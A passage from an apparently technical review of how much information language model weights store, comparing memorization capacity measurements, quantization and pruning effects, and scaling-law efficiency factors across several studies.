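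Architecture mattered little at this training length. Llama and Mistral models also stored about 2 bits per parameter, and so did GPT-2 models without the fully connected layers that normally sit between the attention layers. With only 100 exposures per fact, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter, but Llama models stored 1.3 times less than GPT-2 models, and removing the fully connected layers reduced storage per parameter by a factor of more than 1.5.

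Allen-Zhu and Li also tested mixture-of-experts models, which contain many parallel subnetworks ("experts") and send each token through only a few of them. A model with 32 experts used 8.8% of its parameters for each token, yet an ordinary model with the same total number of parameters stored only 1.3 times as much information. Parameters that are unused for most tokens can therefore store almost as much information as parameters used for every token.

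### Random strings and the scatter around the line

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small GPT-2-style models on random strings instead of sentences. Each string had 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so a token contained 11 bits and a string 704. They calculated the memorized part of a string as 704 bits minus the model's loss on it, in bits. They added this up over all strings, enlarged the dataset until the total stopped rising, and took the highest total as the model's capacity.

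The table gives capacity in bits per parameter for 16 model shapes trained at 16-bit precision. Width is the number of values that represent each token inside the model. The smallest model has 80,400 parameters and the largest has 6.86 million.

| Layers | Width 32 | Width 64 | Width 128 | Width 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.93 | 3.74 | 3.61 | 2.88 |
| 2 | 3.56 | 3.94 | 3.89 | 3.66 |
| 4 | 3.37 | 3.39 | 3.53 | 3.51 |
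| 8 | 2.86 | 3.19 | 3.49 | 3.65 |

The average is 3.51 bits. A power law fitted to all 16 capacities has an exponent of 0.997, give or take about 0.04, so the growth is consistent with linear over this 85-fold range. At 32-bit precision the average is 3.83 bits and the exponent is 0.99, so doubling the bits per weight increased the capacity by only 9%.

The scatter comes mostly from the shape of the network. In the one-layer models, bits per parameter fall with width, and capacity grows roughly as N^0.89. In the eight-layer models, bits per parameter rise with width, and capacity grows as N^1.07. Testing only one of these depths would therefore have shown either sublinear or superlinear growth, depending on the depth chosen.

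A second experiment extends the range indirectly. Morris and colleagues trained models with 124 million and 1.56 billion parameters on real text, then tested how well a model's loss on a passage reveals whether the passage was in its training data. They compared the two models at equal numbers of passages per parameter. With one passage for every 83 parameters, the test scored 98 on the smaller model and 96 on the larger, where 50 means guessing. With one for every 20 parameters the scores were 66 and 71, and with one for every 9 they were 53 and 55. If the larger model had held much less information per parameter, its scores should have been clearly lower.

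### Why the two estimates differ

The estimates of 2 and 3.5 bits per parameter come from similar networks, so at least one of them is not a fixed limit. Most of the difference seems to come from what each method counts. *Linger and Lose* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) applied both methods to the same 16-bit models, trained on biographies. The method of Morris and colleagues gave results 1.55 to 2.13 times as high as those from the biography formula. The published averages differ by a factor of about 1.75, which is within that range.

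Paudel and Sheshappanavar's version of the method compares the loss on people from the training data with the loss on new people, so grammar and stock phrases cancel out. The excess must be information about the individual people that the six attributes leave out, though the paper does not identify it.

Training length may explain some of the rest. Morris and colleagues trained every model for a million steps, with 2,048 strings per step. A dataset just large enough to fill their biggest model has about 36,000 strings, so each string appeared more than 50,000 times, compared with 1,000 times in the biography experiments.

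Both figures are lower bounds, because a better training method might store more. For the same reason, the match between 2 bits per parameter and the limit of a real-valued perceptron is probably a coincidence.

### Counting facts or labels instead of bits

Other studies count memorized items instead of bits. In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) used a table of real company records and defined a model's capacity as the largest number of entries it could be trained on and still reproduce at least 95% of them. At a fixed number of passes over the data, capacity grew linearly with parameter count for models of 30 million to 500 million parameters. A line fitted to the small models also predicted the capacity of a model eight times as large.

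They estimated that memorizing the 15 billion facts in Wikidata, the structured database behind Wikipedia, would take a trillion parameters, or about 67 per fact, not counting the embedding table. This estimate assumes 100 passes over the data. In their tests, capacity kept rising until about 1,000 passes, so longer training might reduce the number of parameters needed.

Lu and colleagues also found that redundant facts took up extra room. Storing a company's registration number, and also that the number belongs to that company, took about as much room as storing two unrelated facts. Models did save room when both facts were about the same company and one largely determined the other, such as its type and its type code. The number of facts a model can recite is therefore a poor measure of how much information it holds.

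Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, did something similar for image classifiers. They enlarged the training set until a network could no longer fit every label, and checked that training had reached a minimum of the loss. With random labels, networks fitted far fewer images than they had parameters, and the number they fitted appeared to grow linearly with the parameter count. But a random label from ten classes contains 3.3 bits, so a network that fits three images for every ten parameters stores one bit per parameter. Convolutional networks could fit more correctly labeled images than they had parameters, because correct labels follow rules.

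A network trained with four times as many weights, at 8 bits each instead of 32, reached flexibility comparable to the 32-bit network's with the same total number of bits.

### A claim of exponential capacity

In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (October 2026), Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts of the form "subject, relation, object", with one token for each part. For 11 dataset sizes from 45 to 49,920 facts, they searched for the narrowest network that could learn every fact. The necessary width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. The largest dataset needed a width of 19, or 4,617 weights outside the word table.

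Counting the word table changes the result, because every subject in this experiment has its own token and the table grows with the dataset. At 49,920 facts the table has about 316,000 entries, or 99% of all parameters. When Basareh and colleagues counted every parameter, they got 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter at the six largest dataset sizes, with signs of leveling off. Over that 32-fold range in the number of facts, total capacity grows almost linearly with the number of parameters, and the bits per parameter are close to those in the biography experiments.

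One more of their experiments suggests that this is not peculiar to word tables. They kept the number of facts at 9,216 but changed how many different subjects there were:

| Subjects | Relations | Width needed | Share of parameters outside the word table | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,216 | 1 | 6 | 1% | 2.2 |
| 96 | 96 | 45 | 74% | 1.8 |

The last two columns follow from the published widths. When the word table was too small to hold the facts, the rest of the network had to grow, and the total stayed near 2 bits per parameter.

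### Adapters

An adapter is a small set of new weights trained on top of a finished model, whose own weights stay fixed. The most common kind, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix, and the dimension the two thin matrices share is the adapter's rank. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) used the random strings of Morris and colleagues to measure how much adapters memorize. They attached the adapters to a language model with 2.2 million parameters and, for comparison, trained all of that model's weights.

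| What they trained | Trainable parameters | Bits per parameter after 16,000 steps | After 256,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 2.2 million | 3.04 | 3.95 |
| Adapter on all layers, rank 16 | 197,000 | 2.91 | 3.40 |
| Adapter on fully connected layers, rank 5 | 38,000 | 2.61 | 3.06 |
| Adapter on all layers, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.42 | 2.99 |
| Adapter on attention layers, rank 8 | 37,000 | 1.35 | 2.03 |
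| Adapter on all layers, rank 1 | 12,000 | 1.70 | 2.39 |

Three of these adapters have almost the same number of parameters, yet the best stores 1.5 times as much as the worst. How much an adapter stores also depends on the fixed model. On a model with random weights, a rank-16 adapter stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because the fixed output scale was too small for the model to give any token a high probability. Adding one trainable number to rescale the output raised this to 3.23 bits.

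Between rank 1 and rank 16, the number of bits the adapter stored grew slightly faster than its parameter count. A rank-16 adapter on a model of 8.1 million parameters has 2.5 times as many weights as the adapter in the table, and it also stored 3.40 bits per parameter. On Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, rank-1 adapters reached 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter, and these figures were still rising when training ended.

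### How training can bend the line

All of these counts rise with more training, which can make comparisons between network sizes misleading. A larger network needs more facts to fill it, so if the number of training steps stays the same, each fact appears less often and the larger network looks less efficient.

Allen-Zhu and Li's results at two training lengths show how large the effect could be. Suppose a network has ten times as many parameters and ten times as many facts to learn, but the total amount of training text stays the same. Each fact then appears 100 times instead of 1,000, and storage falls from 2 bits per parameter to 1. The larger network stores only five times as much, so storage appears to grow as N^0.7, where N is the number of parameters.

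Incomplete tuning has a similar effect. When Basareh and colleagues repeated their search but tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the number of weights needed outside the embedding table grew roughly as the number of facts to the power 1.5. Capacity thus grew only as the number of those weights to the power 0.67. The same architecture had done far better when they also tuned the other training settings. A measured exponent below one is therefore weak evidence of a storage limit unless the researchers trained and tuned each model size equally well.

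### Random facts and real text

A network can learn rules from real text instead of memorizing it, so its capacity for random facts doesn't measure its ability. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on small sets of real text memorized passages until they reached capacity. When the training set was larger than the models could hold, they memorized less and began to learn rules, and their predictions on new text improved. Llama 3 8B, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, is far beyond that point. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorize about 3.6 GB, or 0.05% of its 7 TB of training text.

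In ordinary use, a model may also fill only a tiny fraction of its capacity. Tan and colleagues trained an adapter with 2.2 million parameters on 2,000 addition problems. It stored about 193 bits of extra information about those particular problems, although an adapter of this size should have room for several million.

How much useful knowledge a model stores also depends on the rest of its training data. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies with seven times as much text containing little useful knowledge. With 100 exposures per useful fact, the model stored one-twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without the added text. With 1,000 exposures, the loss was only 1.3-fold. Putting a special token in front of every useful passage reduced the twentyfold loss to twofold, because the model learned which text was worth storing. A released model may therefore hold much less useful knowledge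 per parameter than the same network could, and the shortfall may differ between models of different sizes if their training data differed.

### Low-bit models at full load

These methods can also directly test how low precision affects storage. Allen-Zhu and Li used GPTQ to round their trained 16-bit models to 8 and 4 bits. At 8 bits the models lost nothing, even those that already stored 2 bits per parameter, a quarter of what an 8-bit weight can hold. At 4 bits they kept only 0.7 bits per parameter.

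Paudel and Sheshappanavar asked whether training at low precision does better. They trained GPT-2-style models of four sizes, labeled 2.5 to 50 million parameters, at 16, 8, 4 and 3 bits and with ternary weights. All the low-bit models had 4-bit weights in the word table and output layer. They trained each model on biographies containing 2.25 bits per parameter, slightly more than it could store, a condition they call full load. The table gives the amount each low-bit model stored as a share of what the 16-bit model stored.

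| | 2.5 million | 10 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| 4-bit | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 3-bit | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Ternary | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

The ternary row looks like strong evidence of sublinear growth, which was hard to predict from the loss. At 25 million parameters, the ternary model had 1.6 times the perplexity of the 16-bit model but one eleventh of its measured storage.

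The ternary models did learn. In repeated measurements during training, the 25-million-parameter model rose to about 0.35 bits per parameter and then lost most of that score. When the same model had a third as many people to learn, it did not collapse, even when it trained for as many steps. It ended with more than twice as many bits as it did with the full set of people.

The training schedule caused the collapse. Like most schedules, the one Paudel and Sheshappanavar used slowly lowered the step size, in this case from 0.0005 to 0.00005. They took copies of two ternary models from before the collapse and continued training them at various fixed step sizes. All eight copies trained at step sizes between 0.0001 and 0.0002 collapsed, after 170 to 410 further exposures. None collapsed at 0.0004 or above. Returning collapsed models to the safe step size for 250 exposures did not restore them.

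The collapse starts with the birth month, which the ternary models never learn to predict. Because this error persists, training keeps adjusting the output weights for the twelve month names. In one run, the typical size of those weights more than doubled, and the largest score for a month rose from 431 to 11,879. The model then became extremely confident in months that were usually wrong.

Paudel and Sheshappanavar confirmed this by changing the data. The models did not collapse when the month was removed or was determined by the person's first name. The scores fell again when the whole birth date was replaced with an unrelated random label with twelve values. Lowering only the output layer's step size to a tenth also prevented the collapse in models trained from the start.

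The collapse is therefore less alarming than it looks in the table, because the models became much worse at predicting the month but there is little sign that they forgot much else. Before the collapse, a 25-million-parameter ternary model stored about 8 bits per person, 3 about the name and 5 about the attributes. In a typical collapsed model, the loss on the month rose to about 13 bits, compared with 3.6 for guessing. That one error outweighs everything the model has learned about the other attributes, so the total for the attributes is negative. Paudel and Sheshappanavar's formula counts a negative total as zero, which leaves only the 3 bits for the name and lowers the score to 0.12 bits per parameter. The model still predicted the birth year, city and other attributes as well as before. The random-string method showed no drop for the same models at 25 million parameters.

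A different schedule avoided the problem by keeping the step size high for 90% of training and then lowering it quickly, so that about 23 exposures fell in the dangerous range instead of 230.

| Ternary share of 16-bit storage | 10 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow decrease | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Fast decrease at the end | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

With the fast decrease, a ternary weight stores about a quarter as much as a 16-bit weight at all three sizes, so a change in the training recipe turned an apparent power law in N into a constant multiplier. The sizes span only a fivefold range, and Paudel and Sheshappanavar could not explain why the ternary models stay at a quarter. They also found one 16-bit model with 50 million parameters that collapsed in a similar way, so low precision seems to make collapse more likely but not to be its only cause.

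At 25 million parameters and with the fast decrease, the models stored these amounts:

| Bit depth | Bits stored per parameter |
|---|---|
| 16 | 1.64 |
| 8 | 1.68 |
| 4 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 0.90 |
| Ternary | 0.41 |

The 3-bit and 4-bit models used about 30% of the bits in their weights, while the 16-bit model used 10%. For a fixed amount of memory, 4-bit weights would therefore store about three times as many facts as 16-bit weights.

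### Why 4 bits look harmless on benchmarks

Rounding a finished model to 4 bits was much worse than training one at 4 bits. Four rounding methods, including GPTQ and AWQ, left the 16-bit model of 25 million parameters with 0.12 to 0.17 bits per parameter at 4 bits. At 3 bits or below, they left nothing measurable. Part of that drop may again come from confident errors instead of missing facts. Even so, it contrasts sharply with the result for Llama-3.1-8B, which stayed within about two points of its original benchmark average after the same kind of rounding.

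A 4-bit weight has room for 2 bits of facts, so the format itself is not the problem. The difference is how full the network is. Rounding changes every weight slightly, which adds noise to every output. A network with spare room can store each fact with a wide margin, so the right answer survives the noise. A full network has to fit as many facts as possible into the same weights, so its margins are probably thin. Similarly, requiring a wider margin in a perceptron reduces the number of patterns it can store.

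Benchmarks rarely detect thin margins. The answers to 10,000 four-option questions contain at most 20,000 bits, while a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits at the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured. The questions also tend to be about common facts, and accuracy doesn't change when a model becomes less confident but still answers correctly.

After 4-bit rounding, models with at least a billion parameters retained even the rare English words that Singh and colleagues tested, which suggests that those models were not as close to capacity as the ones trained on biographies. The harm from 4-bit rounding may therefore depend on how many facts each parameter has to store. If small released models are closer to capacity than large ones, the large ones will tolerate rounding better even when both have the same capacity per parameter.

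## What a compressed parameter is worth in scaling laws

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of its training data. Researchers fit these laws to hundreds of training runs, some of which use compressed weights. They use the fits to estimate how many ordinary weights one low-bit weight can replace, and to get some evidence on whether that number changes as networks grow.

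### The formula and the discount

Most of this work builds on a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, often called the Chinchilla law:

L = A × N^(−α) + B × D^(−β) + E

As before, N is the parameter count, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are fitted constants. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is never fully predictable. The first term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the second is the extra loss from too little data. If α is 0.5, quadrupling the parameters halves the first term.

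With compressed weights, the effective parameter count N × eff replaces N. The multiplier eff, or efficiency factor, then moves into the coefficient of the first term:

A × (N × eff)^(−α) = (A × eff^(−α)) × N^(−α)

If eff is the same at every size, compression raises the scaling law's coefficient and leaves the exponent α unchanged. If eff falls with size as k × N^(−g), the exponent becomes α × (1 − g), so compressed models improve more slowly with size than ordinary ones.

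In *Compression Scaling Laws*, Frantar and colleagues fitted a factor of 0.466 for 1-bit weights. The table applies this factor to two network sizes, using the illustrative constants A = 5,000 and α = 0.5.

| Weights | First term at 16 bits | First term at 1 bit | Difference | Equivalent 16-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 46.6 million |
| 10 billion | 0.050 | 0.073 | 0.023 | 4.66 billion |

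A 1-bit network needs 2.15 billion weights (268 MB) to match a 16-bit network with a billion weights (2 GB). Its file is 7.5 times smaller, and this ratio holds at any network size.

The difference in loss shrinks tenfold between the two rows, although the factor is constant, because the first term is smaller in large models and the same percentage increase adds less to it. If compression raises a large model's loss less than a small model's, the large model therefore does not necessarily have more redundant weights.

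### The fitted factors

Frantar published the first law for sparse language and image models with other co-authors in 2023. Panferov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations*, restate it as

L = (a × (1 − S)^b + c) / N^α + (data term) + E

where S is the sparsity. Sparsity changes only the numerator, so the exponent on N is the same at every sparsity. Pruning is again a constant discount.

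Two years later, Frantar and colleagues extended the idea to quantization, using Llama-style language models trained from the start with compressed weights. They found that the same step size worked best for ordinary and 3-bit training, so neither had a tuning advantage. When they doubled the training data in two settings, the factors from the shorter runs predicted the new losses almost exactly.

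Deleting half of the weights gave a factor of 0.871, and deleting three quarters gave 0.622, so each surviving weight was worth 1.7 ordinary weights in the first case and 2.5 in the second. One likely reason is that the pattern of surviving weights also carries information, as *No Free Prune* argues. At 16 bits per surviving weight, the model with three quarters of its weights deleted is 2.5 times smaller than an ordinary model with the same loss, or about 2.1 times smaller after counting the space needed to store the positions of the surviving weights.

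For quantization, the factor depends heavily on whether training rounds the activations as well as the weights. The last column of the table comes from *QuEST* (Panferov, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which rounds both while training models with 30 to 800 million parameters.

| Bits | Weights only (Frantar) | Weights and activations (Frantar) | Weights and activations (QuEST) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | – | 0.857 | 1.02 |
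| 4 | 0.923 | 0.747 | 0.70 |
| 3 | – | – | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.702 | 0.289 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.466 | 0.067 | 0.02 |

At 1 bit, rounding the activations as well as the weights reduces the factor from about a half to a fifteenth or less. Only the column for weights alone is relevant to how much information weights hold. The 0.466 for 1-bit weights is close to the 0.42 of the binary perceptron, although the first comes from predicting web text and the second from memorizing random labels.

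The two columns for weights and activations differ threefold at 1 bit, so the factor depends on the training recipe as well as the bit depth. *Beyond Outliers* (2025) supports this with a comparison of optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight changes. With 4-bit weights and activations, the factor was highest for Shampoo, ahead of the more common AdamW.

A reduction of this size in effective parameters may not show up in benchmark scores. The 4-bit QuEST model with 800 million parameters has a factor of 0.70, so it is equivalent to an ordinary model with 560 million. Yet it scored 39.2% on HellaSwag, a benchmark about everyday situations, while the 16-bit model of the same size scored 39.5%.

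### How the factor rises with bit depth

Kumar and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, replaced the separate factor for each bit depth with a formula. For weights stored in P bits, the effective parameter count is

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))

where γ is a fitted constant. Each extra bit closes the same fraction of the remaining gap to full value, so the first few bits matter most. With the published γ of about 2.7, the formula gives 78% at 4 bits, 95% at 8 bits and nearly 100% at 16. The actual fit includes an offset that shifts the 4-bit figure by several points.

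Kumar and colleagues fitted the formula to 465 models with 30 to 220 million parameters, trained on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens. They also tried other formulas and tested each on runs it had not been fitted to. The formula with an effective parameter count explained 82% of the variation in loss. The share was 74% for a formula in which low precision reduces the effective amount of data, and 84% for one that reduces both separately and has one more constant. The evidence for the effective parameter count over the alternatives is therefore only modest, and they chose it partly because it is easy to interpret.

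The studies disagree more about the best bit depth. Kumar and colleagues concluded that 7 to 8 bits is best for a given amount of computation when weights, activations and the attention cache are all trained in the same precision. QuEST found that about 4 bits is best for weights and activations at a given model size in bits, because efficiency per bit is higher at 4 bits (0.70/4) than at 3 (0.43/3) or 8 (1.02/8). When QuEST rounded only the weights, 2 bits was best.

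Part of the disagreement probably comes from the rounding grid. Kumar and colleagues set its spacing by the largest weight in each group, whereas QuEST sets it to minimize the average squared error. For 1,000 normally distributed weights at 4 bits, the first rule gives an average squared error more than 50% larger than the second. The two studies also measure resource use differently, since one fixes the training computation and the other fixes the size of the finished model.

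### Predicting the factor from random numbers

Panferov, Volkova and colleagues looked for a way to calculate the factor without training any models. Their test takes random numbers from a normal distribution with variance 1, stores them in a compressed format and reads them back. The average squared error (MSE) is the share of the variance that the format loses. A 1-bit format, for example, stores the sign and reads it back as +0.80 or −0.80, which loses 36% of the variance. Their formula for the factor is

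eff = L × tanh(F × log_{1/4}(MSE))^C

An ideal code with b bits per number has an error of 4^(−b), so the logarithm of an error to base 1/4 gives the number of bits an ideal code would need to match it. A 4-bit grid with the best spacing has an error of 0.0115, the same as an ideal code with 3.2 bits. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1. The constants L, F and C are fitted once for each type of compression, such as rounding to whole numbers.

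The idea also works on the factors that Frantar and colleagues fitted for compressed weights. The table compares those factors with the errors calculated for normally distributed numbers with the best grid spacing.

| Format | Share of variance lost | Fitted factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1-bit | 0.363 | 0.466 |
| 75% pruned | 0.276 | 0.622 |
| 2-bit | 0.119 | 0.702 |
| 50% pruned | 0.071 | 0.871 |
| 4-bit | 0.012 | 0.923 |

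The two orderings are identical, even though the table mixes pruning and rounding. In another test, Panferov, Volkova and colleagues added random noise to the weights instead of rounding them, and noise of the same size as the rounding errors gave nearly the same factors. The damage therefore seems to depend mainly on how large the errors are.

The experiments covered about 250 models with 30, 50, 100 and 200 million parameters, each trained on 100 tokens per parameter. The table gives the errors of four scaling laws on the resulting data.

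| Law | Error for pruning | Error for quantization |
|---|---|---|
| Frantar's 2023 sparsity law | 0.00057 | – |
| Kumar and colleagues | – | 0.0045 |
| Frantar and colleagues, 2025 | 0.00042 | 0.0019 |
| Panferov, Volkova and colleagues | 0.00047 | 0.0021 |

The 2025 law of Frantar and colleagues fits best because it has a separate fitted constant for every format. The formula based on random numbers fits almost as well with three constants for each type of compression.

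The factors also multiply when a model combines methods. If half the weights are deleted and the rest have 4 bits, the expected factor is about 0.871 × 0.923 = 0.80. In the experiments, such products were usually within about 0.01 of the fitted value. They were less accurate when 2-bit rounding brought the combined factor below about 0.1, a loss of accuracy that Panferov, Volkova and colleagues attribute to poor optimization.

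The error from compressing random numbers does not depend on how many weights a network has. If that error alone determined what a compressed parameter is worth, each parameter would be worth the same fraction of an uncompressed one in networks of every size. This assumes that weights in large and small networks have the same kind of distribution and that the errors affect training equally at both sizes. The supporting theorem does not establish either assumption, because it bounds how close training comes to a flat point of the loss, not the loss itself.

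### Could the factor fall slowly with size?

A small decline in the factor would be hard to see in these experiments. Suppose it falls with g = 0.1, from 0.70 at 30 million parameters to 0.58 at 200 million. With the constants of Kumar and colleagues, the loss predicted from the best single factor for the whole range would be off by only about 0.03 nats at either end, or 1% of the total.

Details of the recipe have effects of the same size, so they could create or hide a decline. Frantar and colleagues lowered the loss of a model with 100 million parameters from 3.268 to 3.250 by changing its 2-bit grid. When they deleted half of the weights, choosing which to delete within groups of 128 instead of groups of four lowered the loss from 3.274 to 3.223. Even such a small decline matters over a wide range, because at g = 0.1 the factor would halve between 800 million and a trillion parameters.

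Larger models also tend to have more layers, which may separately affect how many bits they need. *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks* (Tarawneh, 2026) reports that the number of bits at which accuracy collapses rises with the logarithm of the number of layers, unless the network is designed to scale down each layer's contribution as layers are added.

A scaling-law factor can also describe the training run rather than the finished model. *The Journey Matters* (2025) fits sparse and dense models with one law by using the average number of active parameters during training. A model that keeps all its weights for half of training and a quarter of them for the rest has an average of 62.5% of its weights active. Counting the deleted weights presumably works because they helped training find a good solution. But they no longer store anything, so the average is a poor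 measure of how many bits the surviving weights hold.

### When the discount depends on the training data

Kumar and colleagues also studied models that train at 16 bits and are rounded afterwards. The resulting increase in loss fits the formula

δ = C × D^0.51 / N^0.34 × e^(−P/γ′)

where P is the bit depth after rounding and C and γ′ are constants. Doubling the training data multiplies the damage by 1.42, and doubling the parameters multiplies it by 0.79. If both double, the damage rises by 12%. Larger models are therefore less fragile at a fixed amount of data, mainly because each weight has less to learn. Kumar and colleagues suggest that more training packs more information into the weights, so that the same rounding error does more harm. This matches the thin margins of models filled with invented biographies.

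The formula comes from models with at most 220 million parameters, but it roughly fits the 2-bit GPTQ versions of Llama 3 8B and OPT-175B. Llama had about 85 times as much training data as OPT and has 1/22 as many parameters, so the formula predicts that quantization should raise its loss nearly 30 times as much. The actual increase was about 40 times as large. The models differ in many other ways, so part of this agreement may be luck.

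The formula also implies that extra training can eventually make the rounded model worse, because the damage from rounding starts to grow faster than the loss before rounding falls. Kumar and colleagues saw this in their smallest model and found that the damage followed the same trend with AWQ and plain rounding. Above about a thousand tokens per parameter, the effect becomes noticeable at around 5 bits and dominates at lower bit depths.

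*Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training* (2025), a study led by researchers at Tencent, found a similar pattern when models use low precision during training. It covers floating-point formats, whose spacing is finer for small numbers than for large ones. In 366 training runs with 41 to 679 million parameters, the formula of Kumar and colleagues fitted poorly, especially for a 3-bit format. The study instead keeps the ordinary law and adds a penalty:

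L = A × N^(−α) + B × D^(−β) + E + K × D^β / N^α

K depends on the format. The law predicted the losses of held-out models with 1.2, 7 and 70 billion parameters.

An added penalty looks like a rejection of the efficiency factor, but the two forms are closely related. The first and last terms combine into (A + K × D^β) / N^α, which is what an ordinary network would have with the factor

eff = (1 + K × D^β / A)^(−1/α)

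For a fixed amount of data, this factor does not depend on N. But it falls as the data grow, and developers usually give larger models more data. Suppose that α and β are both 0.5 and that the penalty is a tenth of the first term, which makes the factor 0.83. If parameters and data both grow 100-fold, the penalty becomes as large as the first term, the factor falls to 0.25, and the effective parameter count grows only 30-fold. By this law, low-bit weights would lose value relative to 16-bit ones as models are scaled up in the usual way.

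The evidence on this point conflicts. Frantar and colleagues saw no change in the factor when they doubled the data, but in this example doubling the data would lower it only from 0.83 to 0.77. The QuEST runs are a better test because data grew in proportion to parameters over a 27-fold range, and a constant factor still fitted them well. However, the floating-point study trained its smallest models on up to 2,400 tokens per parameter, compared with 100 in QuEST, and such a penalty is easiest to see in heavily trained models.

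*Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training* studies models that train at full precision and then switch to low-bit weights. Its law for 1-bit weights is even further from assigning each weight a single worth, because it has three terms that shrink with N, with exponents of 0.29, 0.37 and 0.23, and two of them also depend on the amount of training per byte of weights.

### A theory of when rounding shrinks a model

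Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, tried to derive these laws in a setting simple enough to analyze. Their model predicts a number from M random mixtures of the input features, with one weight per mixture. The variance of the features falls as 1, 2^(−a), 3^(−a) and so on, with a above 1, so a few features matter a lot and a long tail matters little. At full precision, the part of the error that depends on M shrinks as M^(−(a−1)).

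If the rounding error is proportional to the size of each number, as in floating-point formats, the tail keeps its shape and the effective model size remains M. If the error has a fixed size, as in whole-number formats, it obscures the weakest features, and the fraction of its effective size that a model keeps falls as the model grows. For example, with a = 2 and a rounding error variance of 0.000001 in each mixture, their formula implies that a model with 100 mixtures keeps nearly all of its effective size, while one with 1,000 keeps two thirds.

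Zhang and colleagues argue that this explains why Kumar and colleagues, who used whole-number formats, found that the effective model shrank, while the floating-point study found an added penalty. Their support for this has two weaknesses. The shrinkage appears in their upper bound on the error but not in their lower bound, which they attribute to the difficulty of the proof. Their experiments also used rounding errors so small that, by their formula, the effective size would hardly change.

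We can also learn little from the theory about the information in weights. The effective size shrinks because the data and the mixtures are rounded. If only the weights are rounded, the formula gives an effective size of exactly M for both kinds of rounding, and the rounding instead reduces the effective amount of data. The finished model uses an average of unrounded weights, so it does not have to store what it has learned in a few bits.

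### Diminishing returns in loss, linear growth in storage

People use "sublinear" to mean either that each added parameter lowers the loss by less than the one before, or that each added parameter stores less information than the one before. The first holds under every law above, because N^(−α) flattens out as N grows. It can be true without the second, because the most useful information to store is what comes up most often, so later parameters can store just as much information but lower the loss less.

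Suppose the training text contains separate facts, and the i-th most common one appears with a frequency proportional to i^(−a), where a is above 1. A network with N parameters has room for K = c × N facts, so its storage is exactly linear. To minimize its loss, it stores the K most common ones. What remains is the loss on all the rarer facts, which is proportional to the sum of i^(−a) over every i above K. That sum is about K^(−(a−1)) / (a − 1), so

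remaining loss ∝ (c × N)^(−(a−1))

This is the first term of the scaling law, with α = a − 1. Zhang and colleagues get their exponent from the same sum over the tail.

The table uses a = 1.5, which makes α = 0.5. Each fact contains 10 bits and each parameter stores 2 bits, so a fact takes up five parameters. The last column is the share of fact appearances in the text that involve a fact the network has not stored.

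| Parameters | Facts stored | Bits per parameter | Appearances missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 200,000 | 2 | 0.17% |
| 100 million | 20 million | 2 | 0.017% |
| 10 billion | 2 billion | 2 | 0.0017% |

Each row has 100 times as many stored facts as the one before, but the misses fall only tenfold. Per added parameter, the second step lowers the loss one-thousandth as much as the first. The added parameters still store 2 bits each, but the facts they store rarely appear.

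The same model applies to compression. If a 1-bit weight stores 0.466 times as much as a 16-bit one, the network has room for 0.466 × K facts, and its remaining loss is that of an ordinary network with 0.466 × N parameters. In this simple model, the efficiency factor equals the ratio of stored bits, but in real networks the two can differ. Ternary models trained on invented biographies stored about a quarter as much as 16-bit ones, well below the factor of 0.466 that Frantar and colleagues fitted for 1-bit weights, which have even fewer possible values. A model trained on ordinary text learns rules as well as facts, and its weights may be far from full, so compression can hurt its loss less than its capacity.

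We can't tell the two claims apart from the measured exponent α either. If storage grew as N^κ, the remaining loss would fall as N^(−κ(a−1)). An α of 0.5 could then come from storage that grows linearly with N (κ = 1) and a = 1.5, or from storage that grows as the square root of N (κ = 0.5) and a = 2. To tell them apart, we would need to know how quickly the frequency of facts falls in real text, or measure storage directly.

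A constant efficiency factor does not help determine κ, because it measures compressed weights relative to ordinary ones. If the information stored in ordinary networks grew as the square root of N, it would grow the same way in 1-bit networks with a factor of 0.466 at every size. The direct counts of memorized random strings grew as N to the power 0.997 in networks of up to 7 million parameters, which suggests that κ is close to 1 and that diminishing returns more likely come from the falling frequency of facts.

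## Whether larger models are more compressible

If compression could remove a larger share of the weights from larger networks, that would be direct evidence that the size of the smallest equivalent network grows more slowly than the parameter count N. Testing this requires networks of several sizes, trained on the same task and compressed in the same way. The four networks in Deep Compression don't meet this requirement because the larger ones were trained on a harder task. Newer studies come closer to a fair test, but their results conflict.

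### The case that the share rises

In 2020, *Train Large, Then Compress* reported that large transformers lose less accuracy than small ones when their weights are pruned or rounded, so it can be worthwhile to train a large model and compress it heavily. That year, Rosenfeld and colleagues found a formula that predicts the error of pruned image classifiers from their width, depth and density. According to the formula, a wide network at low density can have the same error as a narrow one at high density.

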